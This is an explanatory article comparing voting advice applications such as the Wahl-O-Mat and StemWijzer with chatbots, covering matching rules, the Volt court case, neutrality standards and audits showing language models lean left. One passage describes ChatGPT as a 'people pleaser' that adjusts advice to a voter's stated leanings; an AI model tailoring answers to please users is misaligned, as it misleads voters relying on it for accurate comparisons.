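# Language models as voting advice tools and the neutrality standards they should meet

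## What voting advice applications and chatbots do for an undecided voter

A voting advice application is a website or app that compares a user's answers to policy statements with the positions of political parties and shows how well each party matches. Voters have used such tools online since the late 1990s. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they have also been able to ask a chatbot how to vote, and it will often name a party even though it was not built for that purpose. There is a fairly settled view of what neutral advice requires of voting advice applications, but not of chatbots, which work very differently.

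### The older tools

The first voting advice application was the Dutch StemWijzer. It began as a booklet in 1989, according to *About the StemWijzer* by ProDemos, the partly state-funded civic education institute that runs it. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, in its account of StemWijzer's German counterpart, puts the start in 1985. Readers of the booklet went through 60 citations from election platforms and used a scoring table to find the party they had most in common with. A floppy disk followed in 1991 and a website in 1998, which drew 6,500 users in its first edition. StemWijzer had over 9 million users for the 2023 parliamentary election.

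Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has run the Wahl-O-Mat since 2002. Switzerland has smartvote, and the political scientist André Krouwel of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam developed Kieskompas, the other well-known Dutch tool. Vote Compass started with the 2011 Canadian federal election, in partnership with the public broadcaster CBC. Its maker, Vox Pop Labs, reports that more than 2 million Canadians took part in five weeks. Later editions ran in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2025 census that found that more than 80 countries had had at least one such tool.

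Voting advice applications all look much the same to the user. StemWijzer's 2025 edition had 30 statements, such as that the government should make it easier to build homes on farmland and that the tax deduction for mortgage interest should end. The Wahl-O-Mat has 38, and the user answers "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" or skips the statement. Before seeing the result, the user can mark some statements to count double and choose which parties to include. The result lists the parties in order of closeness to the user's answers, with a bar for each. For each party, the user can check, statement by statement, where it agreed or disagreed and how it justified its position. The user can also change an answer to see how the ranking changes. No language model is involved in StemWijzer; ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025) stresses that people make and check all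 of it.

### How a chatbot arrives at a party

A large language model is a program that continues a text with whatever is probable, given the patterns in the enormous body of writing it was trained on by its developer. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) uses roughly this definition to compare language models with voting advice applications. A language model does not start with a questionnaire or a table of party positions. Suppose a voter types that she rents a flat in Utrecht, wants more homes and less immigration, and does not know whom to vote for. The program splits her message into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It produces a party's name in the same way as any other word in the reply.

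The names a chatbot is likely to give depend first on its training text. That text may include party programmes, news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum arguments, in proportions that depend on what the developer collected. It stops at a cutoff date, so it will lack pledges from the current campaign and may not mention a new party at all.

Developers then tune the model, training it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Tuning changes the model's manner and how readily it names any party. Atkinson and Saproza suspect that the values developers bring in at this stage also affect the recommendations, and they think this effect is almost impossible to trace.

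Many chatbots add retrieval, in which the software looks up web pages or documents and gives them to the model before it answers. This can make up for the model's training cutoff date, but it also makes the advice depend on which pages the search returns.

A chatbot's answer also depends partly on chance. If the model gives one party a 50% probability of being named and another 30%, voters who send exactly the same message will not all get the same name. Recent models often write out their reasoning first, comparing the parties issue by issue, which Atkinson and Saproza liken to the matching in a voting advice application. But the Wahl-O-Mat has a published matching rule, the formula that turns a voter's answers and the parties' positions into a score for each party, and the same answers always give the same ranking. A chatbot generates its comparison as text, so the party positions in it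 and the importance of each issue can change from one run to the next.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok were not built for elections. An AI voting aid is a tool built on a language model specifically to inform or match voters in an election. Its makers can choose the documents it draws on, and they can leave the matching to an ordinary formula and use the model only for conversation. Some researchers have built something similar by adding a chatbot to a voting advice application to explain difficult statements. Because of these differences, a bad result for ChatGPT is weak evidence about an AI voting aid, and vice versa.

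### Four kinds of help

Before an election, voters may ask an AI how to vote, including where to register or when the polls close. They may also ask what the parties stand for, which party best matches the views they describe, or whom to vote for. Questions about procedure have official answers and raise few problems of neutrality, so the focus here is on the other three kinds.

Despite their name, voting advice applications match voters with parties or candidates on policy, which is one of several reasons people vote as they do. Toluna Harris Interactive's *Sondage Jour du vote* (2026) asked voters what kind of vote they had cast on 15 March 2026, in the first round of the French municipal elections. Only 45% said that the list's candidates, ideas or proposals had convinced them. Another 27% had voted tactically, to get a list into the second round without being convinced by it, and 17%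 had chosen the list they felt least distant from. Even a flawless matching tool would have left the tactical voters with most of their decision to make.

In conversation, one kind of help can also lead into another. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent an evening on his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He got a list of the races, set out his political beliefs (he usually votes Republican, though not for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement) and then compared the Senate candidates. ChatGPT stated that it should not "tell you how to vote" but could "investigate candidates according to criteria you choose". In other words, it offered positions and matching but declined to recommend. That distinction may mean little to a voter who has just received a comparison built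 on his own criteria. He can also keep asking the chatbot questions after the comparison, while a StemWijzer session ends at the ranking.

Everything Johnson typed, including his usual party, also became part of the input for the next answer. He called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". The technical term is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that are likely to please the user. A questionnaire with fixed scoring cannot adjust its results in this way.

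### How many voters ask

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, surveyed 1,220 people on the LISS panel, a standing panel run by the research institute Centerdata. It asked how likely they were to consult ChatGPT or a similar chatbot for advice on political candidates, parties or election issues. *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 10% were likely to, 13% said maybe and 77% were unlikely to. The likely share was 17.2% among people aged 18 to 34 and 5.9% among those aged 55 and over. De León, Votta and colleagues, who wrote up the survey, extrapolate to about 1.8 million citizens. That is a tenth of the entire Dutch population, including children, so the number of voters must be smaller.

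In a French survey of 15 March 2026, Toluna Harris Interactive asked 4,145 registered voters online, all in municipalities of at least 3,500 inhabitants, whether they had used an AI tool, "such as ChatGPT, etc.", to help them choose in these elections. Of the whole sample, 16% had, made up of 7% who said AI had confirmed their original choice, 5% who said it had changed their mind, and 4% who said it had helped them decide when they had not known what to do. The share who had used AI was 36% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 1% among people aged 65 and over.

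Many of these users were undecided voters. *IA et politique* (Lévy, 2026), an analysis of the same data by one of the pollster's directors, reports that 57% of those who used AI in choosing how to vote decided on election day or in the few days before, compared with 35% of those who did not. Only 9% of the AI users had always known how they would vote.

In the United States, AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone on 24–28 September 2026, some weeks before the midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer had used it or planned to use it to learn how to vote (12%), to learn how to register (10%) or to decide whom to vote for (10%).

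The figures of 10, 16 and 21% measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Dutch respondents predicted their own behaviour, French respondents recalled theirs, and the American figure combines predictions and recollections. The Dutch question covered advice on issues as well as parties, while the American 21% may include uses that involve no advice. The French 16% and the American 10% are the most comparable, since both concern the voting choice itself. But the French figure is for a municipal election and the American one for a congressional election. The samples also differ, because AP-NORC drew its respondents from a randomly recruited panel, while the French pollster filled quotas online, where keen users of technology are probably easier to find.

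The effect of the question's form on survey results is clearest in France. In February 2026, Ipsos (2026) found that 27% of the French, and 64% of 18- to 24-year-olds, intended to use generative AI to find out about the coming municipal elections. On election day, 11% of Toluna Harris Interactive's respondents, and 22% of the youngest group, said they had used AI for information about the campaign. The gap is wide, although the samples differ and the comparison is therefore imprecise. In the same election-day survey, 16% said AI had helped them choose, so at least one respondent in twenty must have had help with the choice without thinking of it as getting information.

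American polls vary in the same way. In a March 2026 Verasight poll of 1,000 adults, about 37% said they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide on a candidate in the midterms. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll of 1,892 people by Change Research, in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

De León and colleagues suspect that people underreport asking AI for political advice because it seems socially undesirable. They may be right, though the French figures suggest that questions about future use lead to overestimates. A cautious estimate is that about one voter in ten, perhaps somewhat more, asks AI for help deciding how to vote, and that the share is about twice as high among the young.

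### The voters that voting advice applications miss

Voting advice applications reach many people in countries where they are established. Counts of completed questionnaires exaggerate that reach, since some people fill in several tools or the same one repeatedly. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) therefore uses national election surveys from 48 elections in 15 countries between 2003 and 2024. In the most recent ones, the share of respondents who had used a voting advice application ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023.

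Garzia and Ferreira da Silva conclude that the typical user of these tools is still young, highly educated, interested in politics and left-leaning. With other characteristics held equal, a 60-year-old is about 20 percentage points less likely to use one than a 30-year-old. Each step up in education, from primary to secondary to tertiary, raises the likelihood by roughly 10 points, and high interest in politics raises it by about 15 compared with low interest. Age and interest make less difference than they did twenty years ago.

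The main argument for chatbots is their reach. Atkinson and Saproza argue that the people who would gain most from advice seldom visit a voting advice application but already open apps that include a chatbot. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey that NPR cites, and nearly half of people in France use them at least occasionally, according to Lévy. Chatbot users can also write in ordinary language and raise issues that a list of 30 statements leaves out.

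The French survey gives this some support. It found that 24% of people in lower-status occupations had used AI to help them choose, compared with 17% in higher-status ones. In the lowest income group, the figure was 28%. Lévy takes this as a sign that AI reaches people who are far from politics. Age may explain part of the difference, since young people tend to earn less and use AI more, and his figures do not separate age from income. Chatbots do little to reach the older voters whom voting advice applications miss, since people over 55 or 65 are the least likely to use either.

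If chatbots do reach less informed voters, the accuracy of their advice matters more, because these voters probably won't notice when a chatbot misplaces a party, whereas someone who follows politics might. They also cannot look up the chatbot's method, as a Wahl-O-Mat user can. In October 2025, after testing several chatbots, the Dutch data protection authority told voters that chatbots consistently fail as voting aids.

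## How voting advice applications are built and the norms they answer to

Wahl-O-Mat's published method consists of a series of decisions, most of which reasonable people could have made differently. The makers of a voting advice application choose the statements and the parties, work out where each party stands, pick a formula for comparing the parties with the user, and decide how to show the result. These choices can change votes. Garzia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Munzert and Ramirez-Ruiz (2021) that pooled 22 studies from 2006 to 2019 and found that the tools affect both turnout and party choice, although the size of the effect varied with study design and setting.

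### Statements and parties

The Wahl-O-Mat's statements are first drafted in a workshop. For the 2022 state election in North Rhine-Westphalia, young voters worked with staff of the federal and state agencies for civic education and with experts from universities, journalism and education. They wrote 83 statements based on the parties' programmes and campaign statements, according to the local news site ddorf-aktuell (2022), and the finished tool had 38.

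In federal elections, the team makes this cut only after the parties have answered the drafts. This lets the team drop statements on which every party agrees, since they don't help voters tell the parties apart. But it also means the editors know each party's answers when they choose the final list. An editor who wanted to help a party could do so at this point without misstating anyone's position.

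The makers also have to decide which parties to include. The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) opened the Wahl-O-Mat to every party with an admitted list for the 2009 European election, according to bpb's history of the tool. Ten years later, 41 parties answered the 38 statements, according to bpb's *Stimme zu. Neutral. Stimme nicht zu* (2019). The European University Institute in Florence limits euandi, its tool for European Parliament elections, to parties polling at least 1%. A threshold keeps the list manageable but leaves out the parties that voters know least about.

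### Placing the parties

The simplest way to find out where a party stands is to ask it, as the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer do. The Wahl-O-Mat has also published the parties' explanations of their answers since 2009. A party that states its own position can hardly complain that someone has misplaced it, but it can give the answer it thinks will attract voters.

Political scientists who compare parties across countries usually rely on expert surveys or coded manifestos instead. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks specialists on each country to place its parties on a set of scales and averages their judgements. Manifesto projects have coders sort the sentences of a party's programme into categories and calculate a position from the balance between them. Experts make their largest errors on new, small and opposition parties, and manifesto categories can be too coarse for a voter's question. The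 Manifesto Project has no category for immigration, only for positive and negative mentions of multiculturalism.

Kieskompas uses an "iterative" method that combines expert analysis of party texts with the parties' own placement of themselves on each statement (Gatti, 2026, *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe*). A party's own answer can then be compared with what it has published. Vox Pop Labs' *Methodenbericht Wahl Navi* describes a similar method for a German tool, based on a broad review of politicians' public statements and direct contact with every party.

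Whether the method matters depends on what one compares. Da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues (2021) compared euandi's party positions with expert and manifesto placements and found them close, especially to the experts'. Gatti made a more demanding comparison, of the gaps between parties and their own voters, for 60 parties in 12 Western European countries in 2014. For each party and issue, Gatti subtracted every supporter's position from the party's position and averaged the differences. Gatti calculated these gaps three times, first with euandi's data on both users and parties, then with a voter survey and expert placements, and finally with the same survey and manifesto placements. If the methods were interchangeable, the three sets of gaps would correlate strongly.

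| Issue | euandi and experts | euandi and manifestos |
|---|---|---|
| EU integration | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Redistribution | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| Gender issues | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Environment | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| All five together | 0.53 | 0.26 |

A correlation of 0.53 means that one measure accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch comes from wording, since euandi's statements are much more specific than the experts' scales. Little of it seems to come from euandi's users being young and educated, because the figures barely changed when Gatti reweighted them by age, gender and education. The gaps were larger for parties on which the experts disagreed. The figures show that expert placements are a fairly rough substitute for the positions in a voting advice application, and a poor one on the environment. They cannot show which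 method is right because, as Gatti stresses, there is no flawless measure to compare them with.

### The matching rule

Once each party has a position on each statement, the tool needs a matching rule. The Wahl-O-Mat awards points as follows.

| User's answer | Party agrees | Party is neutral | Party disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Disagree | 0 | 1 | 2 |

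A statement the user marks to count double is worth 4, 2 or 0 points. A skipped statement counts toward neither the party's points nor the maximum. The party's score is its points as a percentage of that maximum. bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) gives the example of a user who skips two of the 38 statements and marks seven of the rest to count double. The maximum is then 29 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 86 points. Of four unnamed parties, Party 3 gets 54 points, or 62.8%, and the others get 57.0%, 39.5% and 33.7%. bpb's *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014) gives the same rule.

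The Swiss tool smartvote, which also matches voters with individual candidates, calculates matches differently. It turns answers into numbers: 100 for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no. It then adds up the differences between voter and candidate and divides by the largest possible total. In an example from Smartvote (2026), the differences on four questions are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which total 200 out of a possible 400, so the match is 50%. The gap between "rather yes" and "rather no" is twice the gap between "yes" and "rather yes", which reflects a judgment that being on opposite sides of a question matters more than differing in how strongly one agrees.

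The Austrian tool described by wahlkabine.at (2024) instead codes yes as 1 and no as −1, then multiplies the user's answer by the party's answer, a weight from 1 to 9 set by the user, and a weight from 1 to 3 set by the party. Agreement scores 27 points on a question to which both give the highest weight, and 1 point on a question to which both give the lowest. In the Wahl-O-Mat, only the user can weight questions, and agreement on one question can count at most twice as much as agreement on another.

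The Wahl-O-Mat and smartvote rules are closer relatives than they look. If "agree" is 2, "neutral" 1 and "disagree" 0, the Wahl-O-Mat's points for a statement are simply 2 minus the distance between user and party. Both rules therefore rank parties by the same general formula, which Atkinson and Saproza also use:

score = −Σ (weight × |voter's position − party's position|)

The issue weight measures how much the issue matters to the voter. Perfect agreement gives a score of zero, and every disagreement lowers the score. Suppose there are three issues, each on a scale from 1 to 11, and three parties.

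| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 8 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Party A | 7 | 4 | 3 | −4 | −12 |
| Party B | 8 | 9 | 4 | −3 | −15 |
| Party C | 6 | 5 | 8 | −7 | −11 |

With equal weights, party A is 1, 2 and 1 points away from the voter on the three issues, for a score of −4. Party B matches the voter on the first and third issues and is 3 points away on the second, so it wins with −3. Party C comes last with −7. If the second issue counts five times as much, party B loses 15 points on it, and party C, the closest to the voter on that issue, moves from last place to first.

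If the second issue counts double, as a marked statement does in the Wahl-O-Mat, parties A and B tie. A wins at any weight between 2 and 4, and C wins above 4. A voter who means only that the second issue matters most can therefore get different results depending on how much weight the tool lets them give it.

The distance can also be calculated differently. If the formula squares each distance before adding, it penalises one large disagreement more than several small ones. Party A then wins with equal weights, because the totals are 6 for A, 9 for B and 21 for C. The data do not determine whether this voter is better served by a party that differs slightly on every issue or by one that agrees on two and differs widely on one, so the right advice depends on a rule that someone chose. This also affects tests of chatbots, which often judge the advice against a benchmark match, the party that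 a stated matching rule and stated party positions give for a voter. A chatbot that names another party has departed from that rule, but showing that it has made a mistake requires a further argument.

### How much the choices matter in practice

Because three invented parties can easily be arranged so that each can win, political scientists have studied the same sensitivity in real tools. Walgrave and colleagues (2009) examined the selection of statements, while Wagner and Ruusuvirta (2012) and Louwerse and Rosema (2014) examined matching rules. Atkinson and Saproza cite the work on matching rules to support their view that the choice of algorithm is sure to affect the recommendations.

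The agency's worked example includes every answer, so the result can be recalculated. Without the double weights, Party 3 would still lead Party 2, by 62.5% to 54.2%. The seven marked statements would have to count more than seven times as much as the others before Party 2 overtook it. The result is more sensitive to which statements are selected. Statements 5 and 20 are both marked, and on both the user sides with Party 3 against Party 2. If the editors had left out just those two, Party 2 would lead by 62.8% to 59.0%.

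One constructed example cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that the box for marking important statements may matter less than the editors' choice, which users cannot see. bpb tells users in its guide that weighting makes their result more accurate. That is fair if accuracy means reflecting what the user cares about, though the agency still decides that marked statements count double.

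A tool could at least tell its users how robust a result is. Bachmann and colleagues (2026), whose work Garzia and colleagues summarise, developed an algorithm for tools that match voters with candidates. It estimates how likely a recommendation is to hold when the user has left questions unanswered. The same approach could in principle estimate how likely a recommendation would be to hold if the editors had included the statements they rejected.

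### The display and the Volt case

The makers must also decide how to present the scores to voters. The Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer use ranked lists, while Kieskompas is known for a map with two axes that shows users their position among the parties. Smartvote also draws a spider chart with eight axes, each standing for a political aim such as a liberal economy, and assigns its questions to one or more of them. A list puts one party first even if it leads by a single point, while a map or chart leaves more of the comparison to the user. However, people do not necessarily start at the top of a list. Jensen and colleagues (2026) tracked a representative sample of Danes and found that most concentrated on the party they already preferred, though many also explored others.

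The display also determines which parties a user sees. The Wahl-O-Mat for the 2019 European election went online on 3 May. After answering the statements, users had to pick up to eight of the 41 parties before seeing how well those parties matched their answers. Volt Deutschland, a small party in the election, asked the Cologne Administrative Court for an interim order over this restriction, and the court ruled in its favour on 20 May, six days before the vote.

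Bäcker (2020) sets out the court's reasoning in *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung*. The same court had accepted the eight-party limit in 2011, in a case about the Rhineland-Palatinate state election, but now expressly departed from that ruling. It found that the limit in practice disadvantaged smaller and less well-known parties and so infringed, at least indirectly, their constitutional right to equal opportunity. The agency argued that it did not want to issue a voting recommendation in the form of a table, but the judges could not see why this required preselecting eight parties. They wrote that if the tool was meant to make people engage with the parties' programmes, the limit worked against that purpose.

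Users could go back and choose eight other parties as often as they liked. Stefan Marschall, the Düsseldorf political scientist whose team helps develop the Wahl-O-Mat, emphasized this in his response, which ddorf-aktuell reported, and added that the tool preselected no party. Both statements are true, and the tool did formally treat all 41 parties alike. But the court found it decisive that users had to choose before they knew any of the scores. A voter who has never heard of Volt has no reason to select it and so never learns that it might be the closest match.

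The agency also said it could not make the change in time for technical reasons, but the court did not find this credible. The court added that equal opportunity in elections takes precedence over economic considerations, even if that meant taking the tool offline for a while. The agency switched it off, and a spokesman regretted the decision, according to the broadcaster DW. Volt insisted it wanted the Wahl-O-Mat improved, not scrapped.

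The two sides reached a settlement in court, and the agency agreed to change the tool. A member of the public asked for the expert report on why the change had been technically impossible. The agency replied in bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019) that it had meant "technically" in a conceptual and educational sense, not a software one. Over the years it had designed the Wahl-O-Mat as a source of information rather than an aid to voting, and comparing every party at once did not fit that design. The limit on comparisons was intended to keep the agency from giving advice, but it had put small parties at a disadvantage.

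### The Lausanne Declaration

The Cologne court could apply the German constitution because a federal agency runs the Wahl-O-Mat. The nearest thing to a common code for all makers of these tools is the Lausanne Declaration on Voting Advice Applications. Some 30 political scientists from across Europe drew it up at a workshop in Lausanne in May 2013 and published it in 2014. Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues, in *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*, call it the first and so far only attempt at a framework of quality standards for these tools. The declaration covers the questionnaire, the matching algorithm, usability and the ethics of running such a tool.

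The Declaration's main norms are openness, independence, a transparent method and equal treatment of parties. The established tools do best on transparency. Anyone with the agency's points table can recalculate a Wahl-O-Mat result, which makes it possible to work out what would have happened without statements 5 and 20. Independence is harder for an outsider to check, because it requires knowing who pays for the tool and who helped choose the statements. The Volt case shows that "equal treatment" can mean either the same rules for every party or the same chance of reaching the voter. The makers of the Wahl-O-Mat believed they had met the norm by applying the same rules, but a court interpreted it as requiring the same chance.

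The Declaration has no legal force, and Stockinger and colleagues (2024) describe its contents as minimal standards. Marschall and colleagues, some of whom build voting advice applications, now consider the Declaration largely outdated, citing the much wider use of these tools, polarisation and democratic backsliding, and the arrival of chatbots. They offer a first assessment of what a new framework should cover, but not yet a replacement.

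### Standing criticisms

Even when the makers are open about their method, they can still be criticised for setting the agenda. Ladner argues in *Normative and Ethical Perspectives on Voting Advice Applications* that the makers define the relevant political space by choosing the issues, and that they force parties to take positions on questions that may not matter to small or single-issue parties. A party founded to protect animals has to tell StemWijzer what it thinks about mortgage interest, and its score will suffer if voters disagree. Defenders can point to the mixed editorial teams and to the user's freedom to skip statements or count them double, but this only partly answers the criticism, because users cannot add an issue that is missing.

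Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) note in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* that the wording of the statements assumes some political knowledge and that users sometimes misunderstand them. The formula treats an answer to a misunderstood statement like any other answer.

Another objection is that these tools rely on policy. Ladner observes that they rest on the idea of issue voting and so favour one model of representation, which other theories of voting dispute. Zhu and colleagues add that a list of policy statements does not help voters judge whether a candidate can be trusted. They also report a more basic worry among democratic theorists, that the tools train people to be "policy shoppers" when citizens should be "co-legislators" who discuss and revise their opinions. The agency usually answers that the Wahl-O-Mat informs and does not advise, which is not very convincing for a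 tool that ends in a ranking with percentages. Atkinson and Saproza take a more modest position that is easier to defend, that measuring agreement on issues does not imply that representation consists of nothing else.

The most practical criticism is that parties may answer strategically. Gatti cites research suggesting that they do, and the Wahl-O-Mat's points table gives them an opportunity, because a party that answers "neutral" gets at least half the points on a statement whatever the user thinks. In the agency's worked example, a party that answered "neutral" to all 38 statements would have scored 50 of 86 points, or 58.1%, and finished ahead of three of the four parties that took positions.

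A party that tried this would have to publish 38 explanations for having no opinion, which journalists would presumably notice. A party that turns neutral on only its three least popular policies is much harder to spot. The Austrian rule prevents this by allowing parties only yes or no, but it also forces an answer from a party that really is divided. Kieskompas' experts can check a suspiciously neutral answer against the party's programme. It is unclear how much difference such checks make. In Gatti's data, whether a party had helped place itself had no significant effect on how far euandi's results diverged from the other measures. Strategic answers may have been rare in 2014, or the experts may have already corrected them.

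## Tests that put party questionnaires to language models

Researchers can give a language model the statements from a voting advice application and see which party's official answers the model's answers resemble. In 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte entered ChatGPT's answers in the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 federal election and found that they most closely matched the positions of the Greens and the left. Such tests require few resources and are easy to repeat.

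Researchers can use party questionnaires to test language models in two ways. They can ask a model whether the state should tax air traffic more, which elicits the model's own answer. Or they can ask whether the SPD, Germany's social democrats, thinks so, which tests how accurately the model reports party positions. A chatbot that advises voters plainly needs to get party positions right. It is less obvious why its own answers should matter, since a voter wants the party closest to her views, not to ChatGPT's. Most of the research has nevertheless measured the model's own answers.

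### The models' own answers

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) collects 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements, with the parties' answers, from ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023. In January 2025, the researchers put every statement to six commercial models, ten times each, and told the models to reply only "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". They scored the replies by the Wahl-O-Mat's rule, which gives one point for a match and half a point for an answer one step away. The table shows each model's agreement with each party in percent, with the parties ordered roughly from left to right.

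| Model | Die Linke | Greens | SPD | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 75.8 | 71.4 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| Command R+ | 62.9 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 41.3 |
| Command | 58.5 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 45.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.9 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 53.6 | 52.9 | 45.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 55.5 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 51.2 |

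All six models agreed least with the far-right AfD. Five of them agreed clearly more with the three parties on the left than with the conservative CDU/CSU or the economically liberal FDP. Claude 2.1 appeared almost perfectly balanced only because it kept answering "neutral", which scores at least half a point with every party. When Batzner and colleagues counted only identical answers, Claude 2.1's agreement with the Greens fell from 56.8% to 13.6%.

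The two scores together also show how often a model gave the opposite answer to a party's. GPT-4o scored 34.6% with the AfD under the Wahl-O-Mat rule and 19.5% when only identical answers counted. The 15.1-point difference comes from half points for answers one step apart, so GPT-4o and the AfD were one step apart on 30.2% of the statements and gave opposite answers on the remaining 50.3%. The same calculation gives about 9% opposite answers for GPT-4o and the Greens. Claude 3 Sonnet contradicted the AfD on about 14% of the statements and the Greens on practically none. It leaned the same way as GPT-4o when it took a side, but it took sides less often, which is the main reason its scores are closer together.

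Kurtulus and Kruspe ran a similar audit with the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2025 federal election, published that December as *Political Bias in Large Language Models*. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo (an OpenAI model that was already old), deepseek-chat (from the Chinese company DeepSeek) and grok-3-mini (from Elon Musk's xAI). Each model answered every statement 100 times, gpt-3.5-turbo and deepseek-chat in both German and English, and grok-3-mini in English only. The scores are the percentage of statements on which model and party gave the same answer.

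| Party | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, German | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 58 | 84 | 39 | 63 |
| SPD | 55 | 76 | 42 | 71 |
| Die Linke | 58 | 66 | 37 | 61 |
| FDP | 34 | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| CDU/CSU | 26 | 45 | 24 | 50 |
| AfD | 11 | 26 | 11 | 26 |

Grok agreed with the Greens on 66% of the statements, the SPD on 63%, the CDU/CSU on 37% and the AfD on 11%. This is slightly surprising because xAI's leadership had said it wanted to make Grok less "woke".

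Asking the questions in German raises the models' agreement with every party in the table, including parties that oppose each other. Kurtulus and Kruspe suggest that the German wording anchors the models in the domestic debate. It seems at least as likely that the models hedge less in German. Only identical answers count as agreement, and a "neutral" answer rarely matches any party, so a model that hedges less will move closer to all of them at once.

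Most refusals came from Grok, mainly on religion in the constitution, asylum seekers and the right to strike. Most of the answers that changed from run to run were also Grok's, even with the randomness setting at zero. DeepSeek's answers hardly varied, while ChatGPT's varied noticeably on one statement in English and four in German, two of them about asylum. Kurtulus and Kruspe counted a refusal as a mismatch with every party, whereas Batzner and colleagues, in the July 2024 version of their paper, recorded it as "neutral". A model that refused everything would therefore score zero with all parties in the first study and a little over 50% in the second, so absolute scores from different studies are not comparable.

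The order of the parties is more consistent. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) found that models' average agreement on 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements was over 75% with left-wing parties and around 30% with right-wing ones. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found the same lean, which was strongest in larger models. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026, using the candidate test that the news outlet Altinget made for the 2022 general election. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, all the models came out at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democratic Party and the green party The Alternative.

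### What the models know about the parties

Batzner and colleagues also used their collection to test the models' knowledge of party positions. They asked each model whether a party answers a statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and gave a point only for the exact answer, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4o did best and Command worst. The models were least accurate on the SPD and the CDU/CSU, the two big centrist parties that had led every federal government up to then.

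Batzner and colleagues do not establish why. One plausible reason is that a model can guess the AfD's answer on asylum from the party's general reputation, while a centrist party's answer depends on compromises that differ from state to state. If so, a model could do well on parties at the edges of the political spectrum without knowing much about their programmes.

Models can also be less accurate about new parties. Validaitor, a company that sells AI testing, reported accuracy between 60% and 80% for the models it tried, and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored highest. For the BSW, a party founded in January 2024, GPT-4o and ChatGPT were right less than half the time. These are the vendor's own figures, but the models' training cutoffs would help explain the low accuracy on the BSW.

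Such errors affect voting advice more directly than the model's opinions do. If a chatbot misstates the CDU's position on rent control, voters who care about rents get a worse comparison, even if the chatbot is neutral. Retrieval might correct many of these errors, but the researchers tested the models without it, so the scores above don't measure how much it would help.

### Motions from parliament

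The editors' choice of statements can change which party comes first for a voter or a model. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, object that questionnaires offer only 20 to 65 hand-picked statements and that small changes of wording can alter the answers. They instead used every motion they could collect from a given period: 2,701 from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. A motion is a formal proposal that asks the government to act or states a view. The researchers kept only the part that makes the request, told each model to vote for or against it (or abstain, in the Spanish case), and compared its votes with the parties'.

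The models were small or old by the standards of January 2026. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2, one model built for Norwegian and one for Spanish. In all three countries, the models' votes were closest to those of parties on the left and furthest from those of parties on the right, such as the PVV and FvD in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain. Rewording the instructions changed some individual votes, especially in the smaller models, but did not change this pattern.

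The finding is less clear when Chen and colleagues estimate the models' positions on the scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. In the Netherlands, the models share the economic position of the Greens and Labour alliance and the liberal D66, but on cultural questions they are close to the Christian democrats and far from those two parties. Agreement on motions also depends on how readily a party supports motions in general. A model that tends to answer "for" will resemble parties that vote for many motions, whatever the motions propose.

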